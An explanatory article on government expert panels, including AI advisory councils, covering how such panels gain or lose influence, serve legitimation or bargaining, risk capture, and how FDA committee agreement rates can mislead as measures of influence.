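# Government expert panels on AI: influence, bargaining, legitimation and capture

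## What is a government expert panel, and what can go wrong with one?

An expert panel is a body that a government, or an organisation of governments, appoints to advise it and that includes outside experts. In October 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed a 13-member National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the venture capitalist Jordan Jacobs. The news release describes the council's advice as independent (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days later, BNN Bloomberg reported that Carney would help set the council's agenda (*Carney will play active role in AI advisory council*, 2026).

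To judge whether the council will matter, a reader would also need to know who chooses its questions, who drafts its papers, what its members stand to gain or lose, whether the public will see the advice, and whether the government does anything differently as a result. A panel's sponsor is the ministry, agency or international body that appoints it and receives its advice. The sponsor normally writes the terms of reference, the mandate that sets which questions the panel may answer. It often also supplies the secretariat, the staff who prepare the panel's papers and usually draft its report. In Canada, a small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister, will support the council, while ministers remain responsible for decisions.

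### Four kinds of body

It is hard to tell what a panel does from its name. According to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide for Congress by Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), advisory committees in the United States are also called task forces, commissions, working groups, boards, councils and conferences. Scholars have therefore sorted them by other features. *A new typology for comparing scientific advisory committees*, by Capano, Casula and colleagues (2023), counts only groups of people with relevant expertise whom a public authority appoints and who advise mainly from research or professional experience. Many AI panels have a broader membership that includes investors and former officials as well as scientists. For most purposes, task, tenure and power are enough to tell these panels apart.

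| Kind | Task | Tenure | Power | AI example | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing committee | Advises on a stream of related questions | Open-ended or renewable | Recommends; officials decide | Canada's National Council on AI | US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices |
| Temporary commission | Investigates one problem and reports | Ends with its report | Recommends once | US National Security Commission on AI (2018–2021) | Kerner Commission on the US race riots of the 1960s |
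| Scientific assessment panel | Reviews what research has established | Repeated reports | States findings, usually without prescribing policy | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Technical institute | Runs tests and produces its own evidence | Permanent staff | Supplies results on which others act | UK AI Security Institute | Germany's Robert Koch Institute (public health) |

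If the government ignores its advice, a standing committee can return to the subject at its next meeting, whereas a temporary commission has usually dissolved by the time the government decides what to do with its report. But a standing committee's members can be replaced even if the committee continues. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, dismissed all 17 members of the immunisation committee and appointed others, according to *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, a *Nature* analysis reprinted in *Scientific American*.

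A technical institute fits the definition of an expert panel least well, because the government employs most of its experts. It belongs in the comparison because governments have given such institutes much of the work of advising on advanced AI. An AI safety institute, whatever its current official name, is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. If a company gives them access to its model, the institute's staff can check the company's statements against their own measurements, which a committee that meets a few times a year can rarely do.

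### Influence and the ways of losing it

Influence is a panel's ability to move a decision toward what its members' knowledge leads them to prefer. It is clearest when the sponsor wanted something else. Juan Meza, a mathematician who has served on several US committees, told Michigan Public that one of them advised the Department of Energy against an investment in supercomputers, and that the department's leaders reluctantly followed the advice (*The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, 2026). This is one member's memory of an old episode, but it has the features of a clear case: a known preference, contrary advice and a changed decision.

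Legitimation means using a panel's standing to make a decision or an institution more acceptable, whether or not the advice changed anything. It can accompany real influence, since a government that follows good advice has every reason to mention it. Legitimation can also fail. *Expert legitimacy and competing legitimation in Italian school reforms* (Galanti, 2023) describes three exploratory cases in which opponents attacked the minister's source of authority and the final decision lost support. In one of them, an education minister consulted experts and interest groups on schools during the pandemic and then disregarded their advice.

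Bargaining means agreeing on a text by trading concessions rather than by persuading one another with evidence. Panels whose members represent opposed interests may have no other way to finish a report. However, readers cannot tell whether the members believed an agreed sentence or accepted it in exchange for another.

Sponsor control means that the politicians or civil servants who appoint a panel steer it. Industry capture means that regulated companies cause a lasting shift in advice or regulation away from the public interest and toward their own interests. A panel is therefore not captured just because a company employee sits on it or because it makes one recommendation that companies like.

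A panel's advice can be useful to its sponsor even when the sponsor controls the panel. Capano and colleagues assume, as a premise of their typology, that policymakers who intend to act on advice prefer members from inside government, whom they can steer and who know the administrative constraints, and that they value outsiders more for the legitimacy they bring. If they are right, the independence that makes a panel credible to the public may also make it easier for the sponsor to ignore.

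An invented case shows how all five can occur in one panel. Suppose a health minister has already decided to let hospitals use AI software to read chest X-rays. The minister appoints a panel of five radiologists and statisticians, two hospital managers and two employees of companies that sell such software. The minister exercises sponsor control by limiting the panel's terms of reference to how, and not whether, hospitals should introduce the software.

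On the panel, the radiologists want a doctor to check every scan for the first two years, and the company employees want no checking period. They settle on six months, and in return the companies agree to publish their error rates. The members have reached this figure by bargaining, since nobody has produced evidence that six months is enough. The radiologists have had influence to the extent that the ministry, which had planned no checking period, now adopts one. At the launch, the minister uses the panel for legitimation by telling parliament that independent experts support the programme, although they advised only on how to carry it out.

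Capture would take longer. Over the next five years the companies might become the panel's only source of data on errors, pay for its members' research and hire members when they retire from it. The panel would be captured if it then dropped the checking period because of the companies' money and data, even as the number of missed tumours rose.

This panel's agreement rate, the share of decisions that match its advice, would be 100 per cent on the day of the launch. It would have been the same if the members had simply endorsed the ministry's original plan.

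### What governments use experts for

Christina Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, distinguished three uses that a government organisation can make of expert knowledge:

- to solve a problem, by adjusting what the organisation does (the instrumental use);
- to gain authority for the institution, which looks more competent and better entitled to its budget and powers because it consults experts (the legitimising use);
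- to back a position that the organisation already holds against its opponents (the substantiating use).

The last two are both forms of legitimation, in which the experts' standing supports either an institution or a particular decision.

Boswell, a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh, also set out when to expect each. An organisation judged by its results has a reason to seek knowledge that improves them, while one judged by its statements and decisions has more reason to show that it consults experts. Backing a position with expertise helps when a policy is in dispute and the opponents accept that evidence should decide it. An expert report helps less when the dispute is openly about values or interests and popular support decides the matter.

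The three uses differ in how officials treat the experts' work. When officials want to solve a problem, they tie the work closely to their own targets, take a strong interest in the findings and care little about publicity. When they want authority for the institution, the work fits their policy goals more loosely, few decision-makers follow it and the organisation advertises that the work exists. When they want support for a position, the work covers the points in dispute, and senior officials help to choose the topics, show little interest in the methods and publicise the findings that suit them. As a result, governments tend to give the most publicity to the research that changed their policy least, as Boswell pointed out in *Why 'real' policy impact is so difficult to evidence* (2014).

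These signs are harder to interpret when the adviser is a formal panel. Publicity is weaker evidence where the law requires it, as it does for most US committees. A leader's interest in the agenda is also ambiguous. Carney helped set the Canadian council's topics, which a prime minister might do equally to get problems solved or to win support for a strategy already announced. How the council's advice affects that strategy will be better evidence.

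Boswell illustrated the theory with the European Commission's work on immigration, a case chosen because symbolic uses were likely there. The case can therefore show that such uses occur, but not how common they are. In the 2014 article, Boswell judged that much, and probably most, of the research policymakers used on immigration in Britain, Germany and the Commission served one of the two symbolic purposes, but allowed that more technical fields might differ. AI policy includes largely technical questions, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and less technical ones, such as how much danger the public should accept in return for cheaper services.

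A government can use the same advisers in all three ways. In *The return of the expert*, Boswell (2020) observed that British ministers in the spring of 2020 needed scientists to help control Covid-19, wanted the public to see that decisions rested on science, and cited scientific claims to support their own positions. The advice also served as an "insurance policy", because the scientists could take the blame if the government's policy failed.

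### Rules for panels: the US example

The United States governs its expert panels by statute. By 1970 a House committee estimated that more than 1,800 advisory bodies, with over 20,000 members, were reporting to the president and federal agencies, and members of Congress worried about duplication and secrecy. Congress responded with the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA). A committee cannot meet until officials have filed a charter that states its mission and duties, and the charter lapses after two years unless they renew it or another statute provides otherwise. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", a phrase that has led to lawsuits. It must announce its meetings, open them to the public with certain exceptions, and keep detailed minutes. It may only advise. The sponsor also has considerable control over meetings because, as Stuessy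 and Marchsteiner describe, a federal official must call or approve each one, approve the agenda and be present throughout.

Several kinds of body escape these requirements:

- bodies made up entirely of federal employees;
- subcommittees that report to a parent committee and not directly to an official;
- groups that officials assemble to hear each person's individual advice;
- outside bodies that the executive branch consults but does not manage or control;
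- committees that Congress has exempted by statute, including those of certain intelligence agencies and the Federal Reserve.

The courts have slightly widened the gaps in FACA. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2020) describes a 1989 ruling in which the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover the American Bar Association's committee on judicial nominees, although the government plainly used its advice. In 2005 an appeals court held that a panel advising the president does not fall under the Act just because outsiders join its meetings, as long as they have no vote or veto. But an agency cannot avoid the Act merely by skipping the paperwork. In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, privately chose five researchers who dispute mainstream climate science to write a review of it. Two advocacy groups sued the department under the Act, and in January 2026 a court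 ruled in their favor.

Feinstein and Hemel counted 1,019 active committees with 77,614 members in fiscal year 2017; they held 7,885 meetings and cost about $380 million. The number of committees was almost the same in fiscal year 2023, at 1,021. The second Trump administration then began to close them. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* reported about 160 closures, or 15 per cent of the total, in the year to September 2025, compared with an average of 39 a year since 1997. The White House called the panels it had dissolved "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective".

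Just over 750 committees remained by mid-2026, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the closures and was one of the two plaintiffs in the climate case. That count probably overstates how much advice the government receives. Bloomberg Law found about a dozen panels at the Department of Homeland Security that still existed on paper but had no members. Committees at the Department of Health and Human Services held 91 open meetings in 2025, down from an average of 255 a year over the previous decade.

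## Why do governments ask outside experts for advice?

A panel takes money and time, and it may recommend something its sponsor does not want. Hesstvedt and Christensen (2021), in *Political and administrative control of expert groups*, describe this as a dilemma. Outside experts' knowledge can improve a policy, and their independence can make others more willing to accept it. But independent experts may also reject the government's account of the problem or lend support to the opposition's proposals.

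### Five motives

Governments may ask outside experts for advice because they lack knowledge or need credibility with the public. They may also want to delay a decision or shift the blame for one. Ministers may want a counterweight to their own civil servants, who usually know more than they do about the details of policy. A minister's motive would affect when they create a panel and whom they appoint.

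| Motive | When a minister would create a panel | Whom the minister would appoint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | When a technical question comes up that the department's staff cannot answer | Specialists in the subject, preferably ones who share the minister's aims |
| Public credibility | When parliament or the public doubts a policy that the minister wants | People whom the doubters trust, including some sceptics |
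| Delay | When others are pressing for a decision that would cost the minister support, for example before an election | A large and divided group with a distant deadline |
| Shifting blame | Before a decision that will hurt somebody whichever way it goes | People with enough standing to carry responsibility in public |
| Counterweight to civil servants | After a change of government, or when ministers distrust their department | Outsiders who share the minister's views and can check officials' work |

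Some evidence supports the knowledge motive. Doherty (2013), in *Seeking Experts or Agents of Control*, counted the technical committees that heads of US agencies set up between 2001 and 2011. Agencies with more professional and technical staff created more of them. With other factors held at their averages, an agency where such staff made up 20 per cent of employees would create a technical committee about once in 26 years, and one where they made up 58 per cent about once in four years. Agencies with larger shares of natural scientists, engineers and medical staff also created more committees, but those with larger shares of lawyers, budget analysts and social scientists did not. Disagreement between agency heads and career officials mostly did not predict new committees, which counts against the counterweight motive.

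However, staff composition is an indirect measure of what an agency doesn't know. An agency full of scientists may create panels because its staff know whom to ask, rather than because they know too little. Doherty also left out committees made up of interest groups and committees that Congress or the president created, where other motives may matter more.

An agency that needed only knowledge could hire consultants and keep their advice private. Doherty suggests that experts take more care when their advice is public because bad advice can damage their reputations, as when a medical researcher recommends a drug that turns out to be harmful. Panels are also cheap, since members keep their ordinary jobs and are paid little more than their expenses.

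Public advice is just as useful to a minister who wants somebody to share the blame, so publication alone does not show why the minister asked for it. Delay and blame-sharing are hard to document as motives because a minister who has them has reason to give another explanation. Timing may help to tell them apart. A minister who wants delay benefits from the months before the report arrives, and has little reason to hurry the secretariat or respond to the report afterwards. A minister who wants to share the blame needs a clear, public recommendation from the panel before making the decision.

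### What a minister can learn from an adviser with different aims

Experts often want something different from the minister who consults them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from a better-informed adviser whose aims differ from their own. In the standard version of their model, the right policy is a number between 0 and 1, and all values are equally likely. The number might be the strictness of safety tests for AI models, from no tests at 0 to the strictest possible tests at 1. Only the adviser knows the right number. The minister wants to set the rule at that number, while the adviser wants it higher by a fixed amount, called the bias. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and the number they want. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the minister cannot check it.

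Suppose an adviser has a bias of 0.1, meaning that the adviser wants the minister to choose a number 0.1 above the right one. If the minister believed exact reports, an adviser who knew that the right number was 0.5 would report 0.6. A minister who expected this would subtract 0.1, the adviser would then add more, and exact numbers would soon carry no information.

A coarser report can be credible. Suppose the adviser can say only "low", for a right number below 0.3, or "high", for anything above it. The minister's best choice is the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If the right number is 0.2, the adviser wants 0.3. Saying "low" leads to a rule 0.15 more lenient than the adviser wants, while saying "high" leads to one 0.35 stricter, so the adviser tells the truth. The split has to fall at 0.3 because an adviser who knows that the right number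 is 0.3 wants 0.4, halfway between 0.15 and 0.65. If the split were anywhere else, an adviser near the boundary would gain by misreporting.

Coarse advice is still worth having. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) calculate in *Noisy talk* that the minister's average squared error is 0.031 with these two messages, against 0.083 with no advice. The number of credible messages depends on the adviser's bias. At a bias of 0.05, the adviser can use three. As the bias grows, the range for "low" shrinks, and at 0.25 it disappears. From then on, the adviser would report "high" whatever the truth, so the minister would ignore the advice.

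These limits depend on how the two communicate. If a few messages go astray at random, the minister reacts less strongly to each one, and Blume and colleagues show that some information can then get through at biases of up to 0.5. The model also assumes that nobody can check the advice, which is a more important limitation for real panels. A panel that publishes its data and methods can convey more than "low" or "high", because others can repeat the analysis. The model fits best where a panel gives a judgement that outsiders cannot reconstruct, such as how likely a future AI system is to escape control.

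A minister who wants knowledge has good reason to appoint advisers with similar aims. Adding a second adviser does not always solve the problem of bias. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an ally, a better-informed but more biased expert, or both. In some cases the leader does best to drop the ally, because the expert is truthful only when consulted alone. If the expert's bias is large enough, the leader replaces the expert.

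### When a biased adviser is more useful than a neutral one

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, argued that when advice is imperfect, a rational decision-maker such as a minister may do better to consult experts who lean towards the option he or she already prefers than to look for the most neutral ones. This can be true even if the biased experts' advice is no easier to obtain.

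In a hypothetical example, a minister considers 200 policies, of which 100 are good and 100 are bad, but cannot tell which are which. The minister thinks rejecting a good policy is almost six times as harmful as adopting a bad one, and so approves any policy with at least a 15% chance of being good. Two advisers are available, and each can only endorse or object to a policy.

| | Neutral adviser | Adviser who leans towards approval |
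|---|---|---|
| Good policies endorsed, out of 100 | 80 | 95 |
| Bad policies endorsed, out of 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Correct recommendations, out of 200 | 160 | 135 |
| Chance that a policy is good after an objection | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Minister's response to an objection | Approves anyway | Rejects |

The neutral adviser is right more often but never changes the minister's decision. When this adviser objects, the chance that the policy is good falls from 0.5 to 0.20, which is still above the minister's threshold for going ahead. The other adviser objects to only 45 policies, 5 good and 40 bad, so an objection lowers the chance to 5 in 45, or about 0.11, and the minister drops the policy.

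The minister would lose overall by resolving to obey the neutral adviser. That would stop 80 bad policies but also 20 good ones, and losing a good policy matters almost six times as much as stopping a bad one. Resolving to obey the biased adviser would bring a net gain, because it would stop 40 bad policies and only 5 good ones.

The direction of the bias matters. Suppose a third adviser leans against approval and endorses only 40 of the good policies and 5 of the bad ones. If this adviser objected, there would still be a 0.39 chance that the policy was good, and the minister would approve it anyway. Advice is valuable here because it is unexpected. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the same reasoning to foreign policy, where a warning from an adviser who normally favours a proposal can alert leaders to a mistake they would have to answer for.

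Calvert's argument is strongest when advisers give only a yes or no. If a neutral adviser also reported how serious each objection was, the minister could act on the most serious ones and would have less need for a biased adviser. Most panels give reasons in their reports, which weakens the case for appointing biased advisers. Even so, a minister who appoints sympathetic experts is not necessarily looking for an endorsement.

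A sympathetic panel is less useful if the minister has to convince somebody else. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) extended Calvert's model to a minister who needs parliament's approval for a project. Only the adviser knows part of the project's value, which lies anywhere between, say, −1 and 1. Each person adds a fixed amount for their own leaning, such as 0.5 for a minister who favours the project, and supports the project if the total is positive.

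A like-minded adviser endorses the project whenever the uncertain part is above −0.5, which happens 75 per cent of the time and gives the minister exactly the information he or she needs. But parliament knows the adviser's leaning, so it can conclude from an endorsement only that the uncertain part averages 0.25. That persuades the member with the deciding vote if he or she leans against the project by no more than 0.25. An adviser with no leaning endorses the project only half the time, but the uncertain part averages 0.5 after an endorsement, which is enough to persuade a member who is more opposed. However, the minister then loses some projects that he or she would have wanted.

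Letterie and Swank found that a minister should choose a like-minded adviser if parliament is only mildly opposed to a plan, and otherwise one whose views are closer to parliament's. Ministers who only want to know whether a plan will work can therefore ask their allies, but those who also need to persuade its opponents may have to appoint people who might reject it.

### Why an endorsement needs the possibility of refusal

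An example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) helps show how often such a panel would have to reject proposals. In the example, a prosecutor chooses what evidence to gather and must show all of it to a judge. The same numbers work for a government and its public. Suppose that 30 of every 100 government proposals are sound. The public knows this but cannot tell which proposals are sound, and it accepts a proposal only if the chance that it is sound is at least 0.5. The government wants the public to accept as many proposals as possible. It cannot falsify the panel's verdicts, but it can design the panel, for instance by choosing its members and its standard of proof, and the public knows the design.

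Without a panel, the public rejects every proposal, because each has a 0.3 chance of being sound and the public requires at least 0.5. If a panel endorsed only the sound proposals, the public would accept 30. The sponsor can get 60 accepted with a more lenient panel that endorses all 30 sound proposals and 30 of the 70 unsound ones, since an endorsed proposal then has a 0.5 chance of being sound. If the panel endorsed any more unsound proposals, that chance would fall below 0.5 and the public would reject endorsed proposals too, so the panel must refuse the remaining 40 per cent.

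The share of proposals that a panel can endorse is the public's initial confidence in them divided by the confidence the public requires before accepting one. Here that is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 60 per cent, so the panel must refuse 40 per cent. If the public initially thought that 45 per cent of proposals were sound, the panel would need to refuse only 10 per cent. If initial confidence stayed at 0.3 but the public required a 0.75 chance that a proposal was sound, the panel would have to refuse 60 per cent. A government that already has the public's confidence does not need a panel for this purpose.

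If the public knows that a panel endorses all 100 proposals, its endorsements leave the public's estimate that a proposal is sound at 0.3, and the public accepts none of them. Such a rubber stamp is useless to its sponsor, so even a cynical sponsor has a reason to tolerate some refusals. But refusals do not prove that a panel benefits the public. With no panel, the public rejects every proposal and is right about the 70 unsound ones. With the sponsor's preferred panel, the public rightly accepts 30, wrongly accepts 30 and rightly rejects 40. It is still right about 70 proposals, so only the sponsor gains.

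### Hidden refusals and chosen questions

Real sponsors often have more control than the prosecutor in the example, because they may be able to keep a refusal secret. Secrecy does not help them if the public knows which questions went to the panel, because people can then infer the refusal from the sponsor's silence. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sponsor gains nothing from the right to withhold results if the audience knows what study it commissioned and can verify whatever it reports. They point to clinical trials as a close case, since leading medical journals consider a trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling any patients. A government could do the same for a panel by publishing each question on the day it sends it to the panel.

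If the public cannot see the referrals, it has to guess how independent the panel is. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) study a sponsor who commissions a report and, with some probability, secretly dictates its result. Suppose the panel in the example above has an 80 per cent chance of deciding freely, and the sponsor otherwise secures an endorsement regardless of the proposal's merits. The sponsor can still win acceptance for 60 proposals in 100, but only by appointing a stricter panel that endorses 2/7 of unsound proposals when it decides freely.

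As interference becomes more likely, the panel has to be stricter still. When the chance that it decides freely falls to 4/7, or about 57 per cent, its endorsement is barely credible even if it would never freely endorse an unsound proposal. Below that level the public ignores every endorsement, and the number of accepted proposals drops from 60 to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that a small loss of credibility can cause such a collapse whenever persuasion is worthwhile. In practice the decline would probably be more gradual, because some people demand more assurance than others.

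All of this assumes that people give less weight to an endorsement from a panel that approves everything. Many will never have heard of the panel before the minister cites it, and its approval may persuade them until an opposition party or a journalist points out that the panel has never refused anything. The prediction that rubber stamps lose their value therefore holds best where someone tracks a panel's decisions and can publicize them.

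A sponsor can also make the count of endorsements misleading by choosing which proposals to refer. Suppose officials expect the panel to refuse 40 of the 100 proposals and quietly drop those before it meets. The panel then endorses all 60 it receives. It looks like a rubber stamp, although fear of refusal has stopped 40 unsound proposals. A panel that approves everything would have the same perfect record if officials sent it all 100. To tell the two panels apart, an observer would have to know which proposals officials withdrew or rewrote before referral, and why.

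The sponsor can also word the question so that the panel cannot advise against the proposal. In the invented X-ray example, the minister asked the panel only how to introduce the software. Even if the panel's members were independent, anyone who had read the terms of reference would have learned nothing from the report about whether the software was worth having.

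## Do panels change decisions or endorse decisions already made?

Whether a panel changed a decision depends on what the sponsor would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly. Indirect methods work best where panels answer many separate questions in public. The committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines may be sold, do this, so most of the numbers come from them.

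### Five ways to measure influence

Most research on experts' influence has relied on case studies and surveys. *Studying expert influence* (Christensen, 2022) compared these methods with three others that scholars had used mainly to study lobbying, legislation and case law.

| Method | What the researcher does | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-tracing | Follows a decision from the experts' first position to the final policy, using documents and interviews | Can establish how advice led to a decision and test other explanations | Takes so much work that a study covers only a few cases, which may not be typical |
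| Survey of attributed influence | Asks officials or experts how much the advice mattered | Can cover many departments or countries | Records opinions, and people may exaggerate the role of evidence because it sounds good |
| Preference attainment | Compares the experts' position with the final policy | Does not depend on anyone's opinion of the panel | Somebody else who wanted the same policy may have brought it about |
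| Text reuse | Uses software to find passages that policy documents copy from expert reports | Links a particular report to a particular decision | Officials may copy background material, or quote advice in order to reject it |
| Citation analysis | Counts references to expert reports in policy documents | Can cover hundreds of reports | A reference may be decorative or critical |

These methods could lead to different conclusions about the invented X-ray panel, whose six-month checking period the ministry adopted. Process-tracing would reveal the panel's influence if officials released their original plan, which had no such period. On preference attainment, the panel would get the highest score if the researcher compared the policy with the report, but the radiologists got only a quarter of the two years they had wanted at the start. Text-matching software might find a background paragraph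 the ministry had copied but miss the checking period, which the ministry had reworded. The ministry might also cite the report several times without mentioning the checks.

Surveys can reach far more people than case studies. Christensen cites one of more than 2,000 Australian officials on their sources of knowledge, and another of over 350 heads of unit in national ministries in more than 100 countries on advice from international organisations. But few officials know first-hand who influenced a particular decision, so surveys are better for describing a department's habits.

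All five methods can also miss a panel's success in preventing a policy change. If experts persuade a government to keep a rule that an industry wants to abolish, there may be no new policy document to compare, search or count.

Governments face the same difficulties when they assess their own advisers. *A review of the Council for Science and Technology*, an official study of the body that advises the British prime minister on science, compared the council's recommendations with later decisions in three cases. Its data could suggest whether the two were associated, but the reviewers needed other information to interpret it.

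### Why agreement is not influence

An agreement rate is the simplest measure of preference attainment, but it is easy to misread because two bodies that never communicate will still agree much of the time. Suppose a panel and an agency each independently say yes to 80 per cent of cases. Both say yes in 64 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both say no in 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree in 68 per cent. If each said yes to 90 per cent, they would agree in 82 per cent. An 80 per cent agreement rate could therefore be well above chance in one field and below it in another.

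An agency may agree with its panel far more often than chance would predict without being influenced by the advice, because both usually look at the same evidence. Suppose 90 of 100 applications are so clear that any competent reader would reach the same answer, and the other ten are borderline. An agency that ignored its panel would still agree with it on the 90 clear cases and, by chance, on about half of the borderline ones, for a rate of about 95 per cent. An agency that always deferred to its panel would reach 100 per cent. The agreement rate would therefore differ by only about five percentage points between a panel with no influence and one that decided every borderline case.

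### The US drug regulator's record

In 2023 the FDA listed 34 standing committees. Their members are mostly physicians, researchers and statisticians, with some representatives of patients, consumers and industry. At a typical meeting, a drug's maker presents its evidence, FDA staff present theirs, and members of the public may speak. The members then vote simultaneously on questions that FDA staff have written. The votes do not bind the agency, and its leaders also decide whether to call a meeting and what to ask (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023, *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees*).

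*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 advisory committee meetings that held votes from 2008 to 2015. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that 271 of these concerned the first approval of a product. The FDA's final action matched the committee's recommendation for 78 per cent of the 376 meetings. In three-quarters of the disagreements, the committee had been favourable and the FDA was more restrictive.

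Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, looked at all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's later actions matched 262 of the 298 votes they could compare, or 88 per cent. When the FDA disagreed with a committee on a new drug, it was usually more permissive, which seems to contradict the earlier study.

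The two studies mostly agree when compared over the same length of follow-up. Zhang and colleagues counted FDA actions within a year of the vote. Daval and colleagues reported first approvals both after one year and at the end of November 2022, when an average of more than seven years had passed.

| First approvals of drugs | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a positive vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
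| Not approved after a negative vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Overall agreement | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

After one year, the FDA was the stricter party in 73 per cent of disagreements, almost the same share as in the earlier study. The balance then shifted because the agency continued to approve drugs after both positive and negative votes. (The later column leaves out eight votes that were replaced by a second vote on the same drug.) For drugs that were eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. A company could run another trial in 700 days, so a late approval does not necessarily mean that the FDA overruled its advisers. However, the FDA did not call another committee meeting before any of the 20 approvals that followed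 a negative vote, so the advisers could not judge any new evidence.

Follow-up time explains less of the gap between the 78 per cent agreement found in one study and the 88 per cent in the other, because Daval and colleagues' figure for new drugs was already 86 per cent after a year. The earlier study also covered medical devices, so the mix of products may account for some of the difference.

The 88 per cent agreement on new drugs is well above chance. Committees voted for 147 of the 207 drugs, and the FDA eventually approved 162. If it had approved the same number without regard to the votes, it would have agreed with the committees on about 128 drugs, or 62 per cent, but it agreed on 182. Daval and colleagues offer three possible reasons for this agreement: the advice may persuade the FDA, the members may correctly predict what it would have done anyway, or the agency may organise meetings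 to get the answer it wants.

Very little research separates these explanations. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) screened more than 10,000 records and found 15 studies of how factors other than trial evidence affect approvals. Only one was designed to estimate the influence of committee votes. In that study, *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs*, Lavertu and Weimer (2011) modelled whether the FDA consulted a committee, whether it approved the product and how long it took, using the years 1997 to 2006. A larger share of votes in favour made approval more likely and faster, even after they allowed for factors such as the product's novelty, its regulatory status and media attention.

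This is the best statistical evidence that the votes matter, but it probably overstates their effect. Strong trial results persuade both committee members and FDA staff, and a statistical model can adjust for this only if it includes a good measure of how strong the results were. A better test might use the briefing papers that FDA staff publish before each meeting. If the staff leaned one way, the committee voted the other way and the agency then followed the committee, the committee's influence would be by far the most likely explanation.

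Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from a committee's advice when the members were divided. Officials may give less weight to a divided vote, but the division may also reflect ambiguous evidence that officials would have found hard to judge anyway. Repeat votes are a little more informative. In six cases a committee first voted against a drug and later voted for it, and the FDA then approved all six. The first votes may have led the companies to produce better data, although the FDA might have demanded the data without them.

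Data on FDA advisory committees give no clear sign that the agency uses temporary members to secure the recommendations it wants, though they do not rule out an effect too small to detect. The FDA adds these members for particular meetings, and they made up half of the participants in the 88 meetings covered by *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. Their recommendations matched the agency's later action in 87.5 per cent of cases, compared with 80.7 per cent for permanent members, a difference that could be due to chance.

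An agency may also affect some votes through the wording of its questions, even if it does not intend to. Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, read the explanations that members of the cancer drugs committee gave for 990 votes between 2008 and 2022. Members expressed difficulty in choosing in only 9.3 per cent of cases, which suggests that a yes or no usually captures what a member thinks. But difficulty was more common when the FDA asked whether a drug's benefits outweighed its risks than when it asked directly about approval. One member favoured approval and still struggled with the question about benefits and risks.

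### Which drugs the committees see

An agreement rate covers only the questions that the agency chose to ask, and by 2021 the FDA was consulting its committees on far fewer new drugs. According to Daval and Kesselheim, committees had reviewed 12 of the 22 new drugs approved in 2010, 17 of 29 (59 per cent) in 2011 and three of 50 (6 per cent) in 2021. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reported that committees had reviewed 114 of 482 new drugs over the whole period.

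Accounts of this decline differ mainly because some start in 2010, when the share was just over half, and others start at the 2011 peak. A separate count in Citeline's *FDA Approving More Novel Drugs Without Advisory Committee Review* gives 17 of 30 for 2011, which is nearly the same. The number of drug committee meetings on all subjects fell less steeply, from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. AJMC, a managed-care journal, reported a fall from 50 to 8, but the 8 included only meetings on first approvals, of which there were 26 in 2012.

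The early 2010s were also a high point. Older studies cited by Daval and Kesselheim found that 52 per cent of new drugs went to a committee in 1999, but only 24 per cent did between 2000 and mid-2006. The later rise may be due to a 2007 law that required the FDA either to refer drugs whose active ingredients it had never approved to a committee or to summarise its reasons for not doing so. By 2021 the share had fallen far below 24 per cent.

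Agreement stayed high throughout and was lowest in 2014, at 73 per cent. Agreement can stay high while influence shrinks. Suppose, for example, that an agency decides on 50 drugs a year. A committee that reviewed them all would disagree with the agency's first view on ten and persuade the agency to change its view on five.

| What the agency refers | Decisions that match the advice | Agreement rate | Decisions the committee changes |
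|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 drugs | 45 of 50 | 90% | 5 |
| 10 drugs, 2 of them contested | 9 of 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 10 drugs, none of them contested | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0 |

When an agency refers fewer drugs of the same kind to its committee, the committee loses most of its influence, but the rate at which the agency agrees with it stays the same. If the agency avoids referring contested drugs, the agreement rate rises.

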